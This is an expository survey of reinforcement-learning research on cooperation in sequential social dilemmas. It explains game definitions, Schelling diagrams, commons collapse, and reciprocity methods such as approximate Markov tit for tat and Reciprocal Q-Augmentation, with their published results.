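# Learned Reciprocity and Inequity Aversion Among Reinforcement Learning Agents in Social Dilemmas

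## What is a sequential social dilemma, and why do selfish learners fail in it?

In a social dilemma, each person has a reason to act selfishly, although everyone would be better off if they all cooperated. In overfishing, the usual example, each boat gains from a larger catch, but the fish run out if every boat takes more. Economists, biologists and political scientists have long studied these dilemmas with small games on paper and with volunteers in laboratories. Since about 2017, machine-learning researchers have also studied them with artificial agents that learn by trial and error in simple video-game worlds. These agents face sequential social dilemmas, which are games played over many steps in which selfish behaviour benefits the individual but leaves the whole group worse off than mutual cooperation would.

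Agents that learn to maximize only their own reward usually do badly in these games, and much of the research is about how to change that. Some researchers build in a dislike of unequal rewards (inequity aversion), and others build in a tendency to treat partners as those partners treat them (reciprocity). Both ideas come from earlier work on much simpler games.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and tit for tat

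The best known of the simple games is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

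A player earns one point more by defecting, whether the partner cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Two selfish players therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition can make cooperation rational, because a player's current move may affect the partner's next one. Suppose another round follows each one with probability δ, and the partner cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Steady cooperation has an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting yields 4 immediately and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore better when δ exceeds one third. This argument fails if both players know which round is last. They both defect in that round because it can't affect later play, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start.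 Repetition also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the best reply to a partner who always defects is to defect, however long the game lasts.

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated game and matched every program with every other. Tit for tat, Anatol Rapoport's entry, won both of his tournaments. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the partner's previous move. Axelrod put its success down to a few properties, which Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, list as follows:

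- Nice: it starts by cooperating.
- Clear: others can easily understand it and adapt to it.
- Provocable: it retaliates against defection.
- Forgiving: it goes back to cooperating when the partner does.

Tit for tat doesn't quite deserve its reputation as the best strategy outright. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the tournament 25,000 times using the surviving code of its 63 entries. Tit for tat won 63% of the time, and a more elaborate relative of it, by Otto Borufsen, won 31%. Tit for tat had a favourable field, since entrants already knew the result of the first tournament, many had written something similar, and the average program cooperated 75% of the time. When the researchers flipped 1% of moves at random, tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. In a field of 272 strategies, it missed the top sixteen.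 Most of the leading strategies there had been trained by an optimisation algorithm. They cooperated with one another and appeared to exploit weaker opponents.

### From moves to policies

Tit for tat requires that the partner's last move be clearly either cooperation or defection. In the newer games, as in real fishing, no single action counts as cooperating.

The agents use reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action based on what the agent observes. In recent work, a neural network usually represents the policy.

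The standard model of several such agents in one world is the Markov game. At each step the world is in some state, and each agent may see only part of it. All agents act at once. The state and their joint action determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent tries to maximise its expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a special case with a single state and two actions per agent.

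In a richer Markov game an agent can step forward, turn or fire a beam, and none of these actions is cooperative in itself. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperativeness as a property of whole policies. Their definition takes a two-player Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one that counts as cooperating and one that counts as defecting. The researcher plays policies from the two sets against each other and enters the average long-run returns in a two-by-two table like the one above. R is the return when both cooperate and P when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state, the entries satisfy four conditions:

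1. R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S, so the players cannot do better by taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R ("greed": exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with one), or P > S ("fear": mutual defection beats being exploited), or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear.

Researchers have to judge which policies count as cooperative. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can knock each other out for a while with a beam. Leibo and colleagues measured how often each policy fired the beam. They classified policies below one threshold as cooperation, those above a second, higher threshold as defection, and those in between as neither.

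For larger groups the table becomes unwieldy, since five players already need 32 cells. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced it with two curves. Let R_c(ℓ) be the average payoff of the cooperators when ℓ of the N players cooperate, and R_d(ℓ) that of the defectors. A sequential social dilemma then requires:

1. R_c(N) > R_d(0): everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting.
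2. R_c(N) > R_c(0): everyone cooperating beats being exploited by defectors.
3. Fear, R_d(i) > R_c(i) when i is small, or greed, R_d(i) > R_c(i) when i is large, or both.

The notation R_c(0) is slightly loose. It has to mean the payoff of a cooperator whose partners all defect, because a group with no cooperators has no cooperator payoffs to average.

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots a player's payoff against the number of other players who cooperate. One line shows what the player earns by cooperating, and the other shows what it earns by defecting. If the defection line is higher at the left edge, where no one else cooperates, the game has fear. If it is higher at the right edge, where everyone else cooperates, the game has greed. If it is higher everywhere, a cooperating player always gains by switching to defection, so universal defection is the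 only stable outcome.

Hughes and colleagues also single out *intertemporal* dilemmas, in which a defecting policy earns the most over the next few steps but harms the group later.

### Four test games

A handful of small games recur throughout this literature.

Coins is the closest to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, each assigned a colour, move on a five-by-five grid where coins of both colours appear. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. In the version that Eccles and colleagues used, an episode lasts 500 steps, and two players who each take only their own colour earn about 50 between them. If both take whatever coin is nearest, half the coins they pick up are the wrong colour. Each coin then earns one player 1 and loses the other an average of 1, so the pair's total is about zero.

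Cleanup is a public goods game, in which someone must give something up to provide a resource everyone can use. Apples, each worth a reward of 1, grow in a field. They grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river some distance away, and above a certain level of waste they stop growing. Each episode starts just above that level, so no apples grow until agents clean the river. Agents earn nothing for cleaning and can't collect apples while they do it. Once a few agents are cleaning, the others earn the most by staying in the field.

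Harvest is a commons game in which agents are tempted to pick too many apples and cooperate by leaving apples unpicked. Apples are again worth 1, and they regrow faster the more apples remain nearby. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an empty spot regrows an apple with probability 0.05 per step if three or more apples are close by, and with probability 0.005 if one is. It never regrows if there are none, so a patch that has been picked bare stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. In their versions of both Harvest and Cleanup, an agent can also fine another, which reduces the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

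Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew Schelling diagrams for these three games in *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of such games. Their cooperators were agents trained on a shared reward, and their defectors were agents trained on their own. Cleanup showed greed, because at least three agents had to clean before apples grew, and beyond that number an agent got more reward by stopping. Harvest showed fear, and on the open map a single defector did severe damage because it took the last apple of each patch while the cooperators held back. Coins also showed fear, but an agent did better by cooperating when its partner cooperated. That second result is odd, because the game gives a reward of 1 for every extra coin and Eccles and colleagues liken it to the Prisoner's Dilemma. It may reflect the particular policies used to draw the diagram, which is a limitation of the whole method. The method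 also works with other kinds of agent. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) used language-model agents whose prompts told them either to care about the group or to look after themselves, and a Cleanup variant still met the definition of a sequential social dilemma.

Escape Room is the smallest of the four. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) designed it in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* for N agents, M of whom must pull a lever before anyone can leave by the door. An agent loses 1 for moving and gains 10 for leaving. With two agents and one lever-puller, the best possible total is 9, with the puller receiving −1. The game fits the definition above poorly because if everyone pulls the lever, everyone loses 1 and nobody leaves. The group needs a division of labour in which some agents lose so that others can gain. Ordinary selfish learners either stayed where they were or headed for a locked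 door, and their collective return was negative.

### How the commons collapses

An agent's own return is a poor indicator of how its group is doing, so researchers track several group measures. Most of these come from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), which introduced Harvest.

- Collective return is the sum of all agents' returns over an episode. Some formulas also divide by the episode's length, which changes only the scale.
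- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient: E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), where Rᵢ is agent i's return. It equals 1 when all returns are the same and 1/N when one agent takes everything.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. Eccles and colleagues express it as a share of the episode, so that perfectly even collection scores 0.5.

None of these measures is enough alone. A group can score high on equality because everyone is equally poor, or high on sustainability because it collects just two apples late in the episode. The equality formula also assumes positive returns, but fines of 50 can easily make returns negative.

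Perolat and colleagues tracked a group of selfish learners through training in the original Harvest. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered about and ate the apples they came across, and apples stayed plentiful. Then the agents became good at finding apples and depleted the stock in every episode, leaving nothing to regrow by about step 500. Nearly all of them ended up worse off, and at the low point the agents collected less than half of what they had collected when acting at random.

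The totals recovered from about episode 1,500, mainly because the agents learned to remove one another from the field rather than to harvest with restraint. In this version they could not fine one another, but they could hit one another with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps. They used it more and more, which left fewer agents harvesting at any moment. With the beam switched off, the final policies were much less sustainable. Fines do not remove agents from the field, which may be why the selfish agents that Eccles and colleagues trained in the later version ended with a sustainability of only 0.1.

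Hughes and colleagues give two reasons why agents find it so hard to learn to escape the dilemma. The first is the collective action problem. An agent that leaves an apple unpicked bears the whole loss, and a neighbour probably gets the apple. The second is the delay, which makes temporal credit assignment difficult because the agent has to connect an apple it picks now with a shortage hundreds of steps later. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Perolat and colleagues used, an apple 500 steps away is worth less than a hundredth of an apple now.

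Collective action looks like a harder obstacle in Harvest than the delay. When Perolat and colleagues put a single agent on a small map, it learned a nearly optimal, sustainable way of harvesting despite the delay. The comparison is imperfect because the map was different, but an agent with no neighbours does get the benefit of its own restraint. Escape Room also suggests this, because selfish learners fail there even though the sacrifice and the benefit are only moments apart.

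The usual training method also makes cooperation harder to learn. Selfish learners in these experiments are "independent", which Leibo and colleagues explain means that each agent treats the others as part of a changing environment and doesn't reason about how its own behaviour affects what they learn. The reason to cooperate in a repeated game is that a partner will respond to how it is treated. But these agents start out behaving randomly, so at first they neither retaliate against defection nor reciprocate cooperation.

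Patience does not reliably help either. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which self-interested reinforcement learners learn to cooperate, provided they value the future enough, which agrees with the calculation for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In Gathering, however, Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor defected more readily. Knocking out a rival brings no immediate reward, but it lets the remaining player collect the apples alone afterward. A patient agent cooperates if the delayed reward comes from cooperating, but in some games it comes from aggression. The general picture in the more complex games has not changed much since 2017, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) still takes the failure of independent deep learners as its starting point.

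### Why not reward everyone for the group's total?

If selfish rewards are the trouble, the designer could simply give every agent the group's total as its reward. This helps a great deal. Guo and colleagues compared it with purely individual rewards and with mixtures in which another agent's reward counts for some fraction of one's own. Their mean returns for three of the games were:

| Game | Own reward only | Others' rewards count half | Group total |
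|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| Harvest (open map) | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |

In Open Harvest, the agents needed the full group reward. In Cleanup, they earned nothing on individual rewards, but did far better with half the group reward than with all of it, even allowing for the wide variation between runs.

A likely reason is that an agent can infer little about its own contribution from a shared reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes two forms of this problem. An agent may receive "spurious" rewards for things a teammate did out of its sight, and so learn to repeat whatever it was doing at the time. It may also become a "lazy agent". The paper's example is a two-player football team rewarded for the number of goals it scores. Once one player shoots better than the other,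 every practice shot by the weaker player lowers the team's score on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves. Both players are rewarded for the same goals, so this laziness is not selfishness. The problem grows with the size of the group, because each agent's actions affect a smaller share of the reward.

Agents trained to maximize the group's total reward have learned to contribute when their partners share that aim, but Eccles and colleagues point out that a selfish learner who joins such a group can free-ride on the others' work.

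The method also requires someone to know every agent's reward. The designer of a simulation can read these rewards directly, but *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* notes that this signal rarely exists outside simulations, and Hughes and colleagues mention privacy as one reason it may be unavailable. Even when the rewards are public, the agents may belong to different people, and Yang and colleagues observe that self-interested parties may not adopt a global reward. An owner who accepts one agrees to let their own agent lose reward whenever the rest of the group gains more than it loses.

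## How can an agent play tit for tat when no single action counts as cooperation?

In Coins or Harvest, an agent can't play tit for tat just by copying its partner's last move. A step to the left may take a player towards its own coin, towards its partner's coin, or out of the way. To reciprocate, an agent has to work out whether its partner has defected, how long to punish, and when to cooperate again.

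Most of the methods in this section give the agent a cooperative policy and an uncooperative one, and a rule for switching between them. They differ mainly in that rule.

### How much to punish, and how soon

Even in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the length of a punishment affects whether it deters defection. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares tit for tat with grim trigger, a strategy that never cooperates again after the partner's first defection. The paper uses payoffs of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. With a discount factor of 0.6, a player facing tit for tat earns 7.5 by always cooperating, 6.5 by always defecting and 7.8 by alternating between the two. Alternating earns the most because tit for tat punishes each defection for only one round. With a discount factor of 0.8, the same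 three strategies earn 15, 9 and 13.9, so steady cooperation is best. On these payoffs, grim trigger deters defection once the discount factor passes one half, while tit for tat, the milder punishment, requires more patient partners, with a discount factor above two thirds.

Harsh punishment, however, works badly when players make mistakes. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, mostly with a one-in-eight chance that the computer would reverse a player's move. In the games with errors where the payoffs made cooperation sustainable, players still cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in comparable games without errors. Few players in the games with errors used tit for tat. The most common cooperative strategies punished only after two or three defections,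 and the successful strategies were lenient too. An artificial agent in a grid world has similar reasons to be lenient, because it can easily misjudge what its partner is doing.

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) tested whether two selfish agents would learn a good rule by themselves in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents could remember the previous round, and every game started as if both had just cooperated. They could have learned tit for tat or grim trigger, but they cooperated reliably only when the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the better move whatever the partner did. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore wrote the switching rule by hand and used learning for the policies.

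### Approximate Markov tit for tat

They call their method approximate Markov tit for tat. The agent prepares by self-play, which means that it trains against a copy of itself. When both copies receive the sum of the two rewards, they learn a cooperative policy. When each receives only its own reward, they learn a selfish policy, which later serves as the punishment. The agent then meets an unknown partner and proceeds as follows:

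1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. At each step it compares the partner's action with the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen. If they match, it records no debt.
3. If they differ, it simulates many continuations of the game. In half of them the partner begins with the action it really took, and in the other half with the cooperative action. Both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average total reward is the estimated gain from deviating.
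4. It adds this gain to a running debt.
5. If the debt passes a threshold T, it uses more simulations to find how many steps of selfish play would cost the partner more than α times the debt, where α is greater than 1.
6. It plays the selfish policy for that many steps, clears the debt and goes back to cooperating.

The gain in step 3 is D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*), where s is the current state, a is the partner's action and a* is the cooperative action. Q is the partner's expected return if it takes the given action and both players cooperate afterwards. In Coins, a blue player that steps onto a red coin gains about 1. If it takes a different route of the same length to a blue coin, it gains nothing, so the agent does not count this as defection.

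Raising the setting T makes the agent less likely to punish because of a faulty estimate, but it also lets the partner cheat more without being punished. Raising the other setting, α, increases both the partner's loss from cheating and the harm from false alarms.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, under ideal conditions, the partner does best to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating. The proof assumes that the agent's estimates are exact and that, during a punishment, the selfish policy is the best reply to itself. In every state, the partner's loss from a permanent switch to mutual selfishness is also assumed to be greater than its largest possible gain from one deviation, divided by the discount factor because punishment starts one step late. Finally, the proof assumes that any cooperative policy for one player can be paired with any cooperative policy for the other, and that all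 such pairs divide the rewards in the same way.

Tests of the method in Coins used 100 separately trained pairs of agents. The table gives the average return of the strategy in each row against the partner in each column.

| | Always cooperative partner | Always selfish partner | Approximate Markov tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperative** | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| **Always selfish** | 109 | 2 | 32 |
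| **Approximate Markov tit for tat** | 69 | −14 | 63 |

A partner facing this agent earns 65 by cooperating and 32 by being selfish, so it should cooperate. Two of these agents also do nearly as well together as two unconditional cooperators. A selfish partner can still exploit the agent to some extent. The agent loses 14 against such a partner, when it could have earned 2 by being selfish itself, because the partner can take advantage of it each time it returns to cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment to limit this.

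A version of grim trigger did much worse. It assumed its partner had defected whenever the partner's action differed from its own cooperative policy, and then stayed selfish for the rest of the game. Two such agents earned 2 each, the same as two selfish ones. Separately trained cooperators seldom make exactly the same moves, so a workable rule has to be based on what the partner gained.

The results were weaker in the Pong Player's Dilemma, a version of the Atari game in which a player gains 1 for scoring and the other player loses 2. The best joint plan is to pass the ball back and forth without scoring. Two selfish agents ended with −7 each, two cooperators with −1, and two approximate Markov tit-for-tat agents with −2. It is less clear how well the method discouraged selfish partners. According to the paper's summary, a partner earns 2.5 more by cooperating, but in the full tournament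 results, cooperative and selfish partners both end with −4. The summary also lists the agent's loss from exploitation as 1, while the full results imply 4. In a later test with the same trained policies, the same two researchers found an incentive of 2.6 and a loss of 5.2. There is probably some incentive to cooperate in Pong, but it is small compared with the 14 points that a selfish player gains from an unconditional cooperator.

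Lerer and Peysakhovich also let a new selfish agent learn Coins against a fixed partner. It learned to take every coin whether the partner always cooperated or was always selfish. Against approximate Markov tit for tat, it learned to cooperate, and both players ended up better off. The tit for tat agent produced this effect by following a fixed rule with no model of learning, whereas learning-aware agents pursue it deliberately by taking into account how their behaviour changes what a partner learns. The researchers could not get the same experiment to work in Pong because the training algorithm was unstable with the settings they needed.

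The method requires the agent to see its partner's actions, know its partner's rewards and have an accurate simulator. Simulating at every step is slow, and learning Q in advance is difficult. Cooperative players in Coins never take each other's coins, so their games contain no data on what happens when someone does. Learning a good enough Q required additional training games with selfish and random moves.

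Eccles and colleagues object more broadly that real reciprocity involves matching many kinds of behaviour and can't be reduced to a choice between two policies fixed in advance. They instead train a network to estimate how one agent's behaviour affects another's return. They acknowledge that their agents did not reach the near-perfect cooperation that approximate Markov tit for tat achieved in Coins.

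### Partial cooperation and rival ideas of fairness

A partner may also cooperate only partly. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) allows for this by blending the cooperative and selfish policies. If the cooperative policy chooses an action with probability p and the selfish one with probability q, a policy with cooperation degree w chooses it with probability wp + (1 − w)q. A trained neural network estimates the partner's degree of cooperation from recent play, and the agent responds with a degree slightly higher than that estimate.

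That small excess lets cooperation get started. Two selfish agents that matched each other exactly would stay selfish, but if each responds with slightly more cooperation than it receives, both gradually become more cooperative. A partner that never responds can exploit only the small excess. In Gathering and in a simpler fruit-collecting game, pairs that began with selfish policies reached full cooperation. The weakness is that the network needs time to recognise a change of behaviour, so if the partner changes often enough, the agent keeps reacting to a policy that the partner has already dropped.

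Partners can also disagree about what cooperation is. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two players earn 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 and 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if their choices differ. Bach gives the larger total, while Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. Maximizing the total and helping the worse-off player are both reasonable goals, but an agent trained for one will earn nothing when paired with an agent trained for the other, and so will its partner.

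In a version of Coins with more than one fair outcome, agents using approximate Markov tit for tat sometimes punished a partner for pursuing a different fair outcome, as if it were cheating. Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable goals to check before punishing. If the partner's behaviour fitted another goal on the list, the agent chose its own goal again at random. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, coordination then failed only when the two agents' lists had no goal in common. The drawback is that an agent that accepts either goal will end up pursuing whichever one its partner insists on.

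### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, propose a much simpler test. The agent ignores the partner's actions and looks only at its own average reward so far. If the average is above a threshold it cooperates, and otherwise it plays selfishly. The threshold is

T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD

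where ρ_CC is the agent's long-run reward per step when both players cooperate, ρ_CD is its reward when it cooperates with a selfish partner, and α (between 0 and 1) sets how lenient it is. This α has nothing to do with the α of the earlier method.

The rule suits games in which players can't see each other. In Fishery, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake. Each fish starts young on one side and matures as it swims to the other. A young fish is worth 1 to whoever catches it and a mature one is worth 3, so both agents do best if they leave the young fish alone. Neither can see what the other catches, but an agent with a greedy partner will find that few mature fish arrive. Agents using the rule cooperated with cooperators and soon limited their losses against selfish partners.

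Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees. If the partner always cooperates, both players' average rewards approach what they would earn from mutual cooperation. If the partner holds the agent's long-run average below T, the partner's own average can't exceed what it would earn from mutual selfishness. The proof requires a game in which long-run averages do not depend on the starting state. Harvest does not meet this condition because a patch picked bare does not grow back.

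The guarantees also let a partner cheat a little at a time, as long as the agent's average stays just above T. An agent that reacts to its average is also slow to respond to cheating, and the delay grows with how long the partner has cooperated. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives the agent a reward of 2 per step, being exploited gives it 0, and T is 1.5. After 300 cooperative steps, the agent has earned 600. If the partner then turns selfish, the agent's average takes another 100 steps to fall to 1.5.

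When an agent uses approximate Markov tit for tat, its partner can wait until the punishment ends, whatever the partner does in the meantime. Under the reward rule, the partner has to bring the agent's average reward back above the threshold, for instance by cooperating while the agent is still selfish. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize". Two agents that both follow the reward rule could have trouble recovering from a run of bad luck, because once both averages fall below the threshold, neither agent cooperates to raise the other's.

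In games of limited length, the agent adjusts its threshold at every step. It simulates a batch of games between two cooperators and another between a cooperator and a selfish player, then sets the threshold a little below the poorer results from the first batch. In ordinary Pong, this method worked about as well as approximate Markov tit for tat and needed much less computation.

They then made Pong riskier. Instead of losing 2 for each point conceded, a player had a one-in-ten chance of losing 20. The expected loss was the same, but an agent could now concede several points before losing any reward. The table gives results for both versions, with 1,000 steps per game in the risky one. "Change against a selfish partner" compares the agent's return with what it would have earned by being selfish too.

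| | Return with its own kind | Change against a selfish partner | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary Pong: own-reward rule** | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| **Ordinary Pong: approximate Markov tit for tat** | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| **Risky Pong: own-reward rule** | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| **Risky Pong: approximate Markov tit for tat** | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the risky game, a partner of the own-reward agent earned 5.7 more by being selfish, so the own-reward rule no longer encouraged cooperation. Approximate Markov tit for tat still did, because it estimates the expected effect of an action when the partner takes it. Longer games should help the own-reward rule because luck evens out, but the more random the rewards are, the longer the games need to be.

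The rule can also punish someone who tried to cooperate. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a person who divides money by choosing one of two dice, a fair one that usually leads to an even split and an unfair one that usually does not. If the person chooses the fair die but it gives an uneven split, they count as a defector when judged by the outcome but not when judged by their intention. In experiments, people react strongly to the result of the roll itself. The researchers conclude that a good agent will need to use evidence about both intentions and outcomes.

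### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Both methods described so far train their cooperative policy on the sum of the two players' rewards, so training requires the partner's rewards. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) try to remove this requirement in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. Their agent learns from its own rewards and estimates its partner's interests by evaluating the partner's situation as if it were its own.

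The agent learns a value function Q(s, a, b), which is its own expected return when it takes action a and the partner takes action b in state s. It also trains a model of the partner. A neural network condenses the history of play into a short summary, and the model uses this summary to predict how the partner will respond to each action the agent might take. Write b̂(a) for the predicted response to a. The agent then forms two new values:

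- Cooperative value: Q(s, a, b) + α_C Q(s, b̂(a), a)
- Hostile value: Q(s, a, b) − α_D Q(s, b̂(a), a)

The second term in each is the agent's own value function with the two actions swapped, which approximates the situation's value to the partner. The weights α_C and α_D set how much the partner's value counts. The agent learns one policy from each value. Unlike the selfish policies above, the hostile policy treats the partner's loss as a gain.

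A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows the effect. Morri and colleagues use the same payoffs as Leibo and colleagues. Suppose that both weights are 1 and the partner acts as predicted:

| Agent's action | Partner's action | Agent's payoff | Estimated payoff of partner | Cooperative value | Hostile value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
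| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The cooperative value is higher for cooperating than for defecting, even when the partner defects. An agent that always followed the cooperative policy would therefore be easy to exploit. Morri and colleagues confirmed this by pairing such an agent with a selfish learner that used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative agent earned 0.7 per round and the selfish learner earned 3.7.

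To protect itself, the agent decides when to turn hostile by a cumulative-sum test, a technique from industrial quality control for noticing when a process has gone wrong. After each step it calculates a shortfall, δ, which is the value it would expect if the partner were cooperative minus the value given what the partner really did. It can't see the partner's policy, so it takes its own cooperative policy as the standard. It then updates a running score:

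G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + δ_t)

When G passes a threshold, the agent plays its hostile policy for K steps, resets G to zero and returns to cooperation. The term for the partner's position is the same on both sides of the subtraction and cancels, so δ measures only the harm to the agent.

For example, suppose the threshold is 5, K is 3, only immediate payoffs count, and the agent's own cooperative policy cooperates 90% of the time. When the agent cooperates, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. The shortfall is 2.7 − 3 = −0.3 if the partner cooperates and 2.7 − 0 = 2.7 if the partner defects.

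| Round | Partner's action | δ | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | Defect | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Cooperate | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | Defect | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The score passes 5 in round 4, so the agent defects in rounds 5 to 7 and cooperates again in round 8. Even if the partner also defects during the punishment, it earns 1 in each of those three rounds instead of the 3 it could have had. It therefore loses 6, which outweighs the 2 it gained from its two earlier defections.

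Because G can't fall below zero, a partner can't build up a surplus of cooperation to offset later defections, as it can when the agent tracks an average. The partner can still exploit the agent's tolerance. With these settings, nine cooperative rounds cancel one defection, so a partner that defects in every tenth round never triggers a punishment. The designer also has to choose a suitable punishment length, K, in advance, whereas approximate Markov tit for tat calculates a length that will outweigh the partner's gain.

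The switching agent did very well in simple repeated games. Morri and colleagues paired it with the PPO learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting together, but a player who hunts alone loses. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10, and both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. The table shows the players' joint reward per round.

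| Game | Two PPO learners | PPO with pretrained switching agent | PPO with switching agent that is still learning | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

Switching added slightly less to the joint reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma than the full rise from 2 to 5.99, because the purely cooperative agent and its exploiter already earned 4.4 between them. But a joint reward so close to 6 is possible only if both players nearly always cooperate, earning about 3 each. Switching raised the agent's own reward from 0.7 to about 3, and its partner learned to cooperate. Switching worked even when the agent was learning both of its policies during the same games.

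The switching agent did not clearly help in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player Cleanup on a four-by-five grid in which an agent can also zap the other out of play for five rounds. Joint reward was 14 (± 5) with two PPO learners, 18 (± 5) when one player was the purely cooperative agent, and 16 (± 2) when one player was the switching agent. Each figure averages only five runs, and the ranges overlap so much that the order could be due to chance. The switching agent got its partner to clean somewhat more, but it also tried to zap about twice as often as the cooperative agent did. Morri and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty in this game is coordination. A zapped partner can't clean, so punishment delays work that both players need.

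Part of the trouble may be that, to take the partner's point of view, the formula swaps the two actions but leaves the state unchanged. That makes no difference in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players' situations are alike. In a grid world, however, the formula estimates what the partner's action would be worth to the agent from the agent's own square, so an agent in the orchard could badly misjudge the interests of a partner at the river.

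The two players' payoffs don't have to be identical. Pairs of cooperative agents still reached the best joint outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma when one of them received 9, 7, −2 and −4 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0. But the players need the same actions and roughly the same order of preferences, or the agent's own values will be a poor guide to its partner's. Taking the partner's position in this way doesn't necessarily amount to concern for the partner, since the hostile policy uses the same estimate to do harm.

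### More than two players

Morri and colleagues limit their method to two players because, with only one partner, it is always clear whom to blame and punish. In larger groups, an agent may be unable to retaliate against the player who harmed it.

Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022) built a four-player game around this problem in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*. Each player can collect coins in a separate room. When anyone collects a coin, the player of that colour gains 2, and the collector loses 1 if the coin is another player's colour. In the circular version, A's room holds only B's coins, B's room holds C's, C's room holds D's and D's room holds A's. All four players gain if they all collect coins for each other, but B cannot repay A directly.

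Ordinary tit for tat failed here. The group's total reward per 100 steps was 5.8, compared with 2.1 for selfish agents and 67.8 for unconditional cooperators. Le Gléau and colleagues replaced ordinary tit for tat with a version that maps who can help whom and looks for closed loops of cooperation. An agent helps the next player in the loop as long as it keeps receiving help in return. This version raised the total to 65.3.

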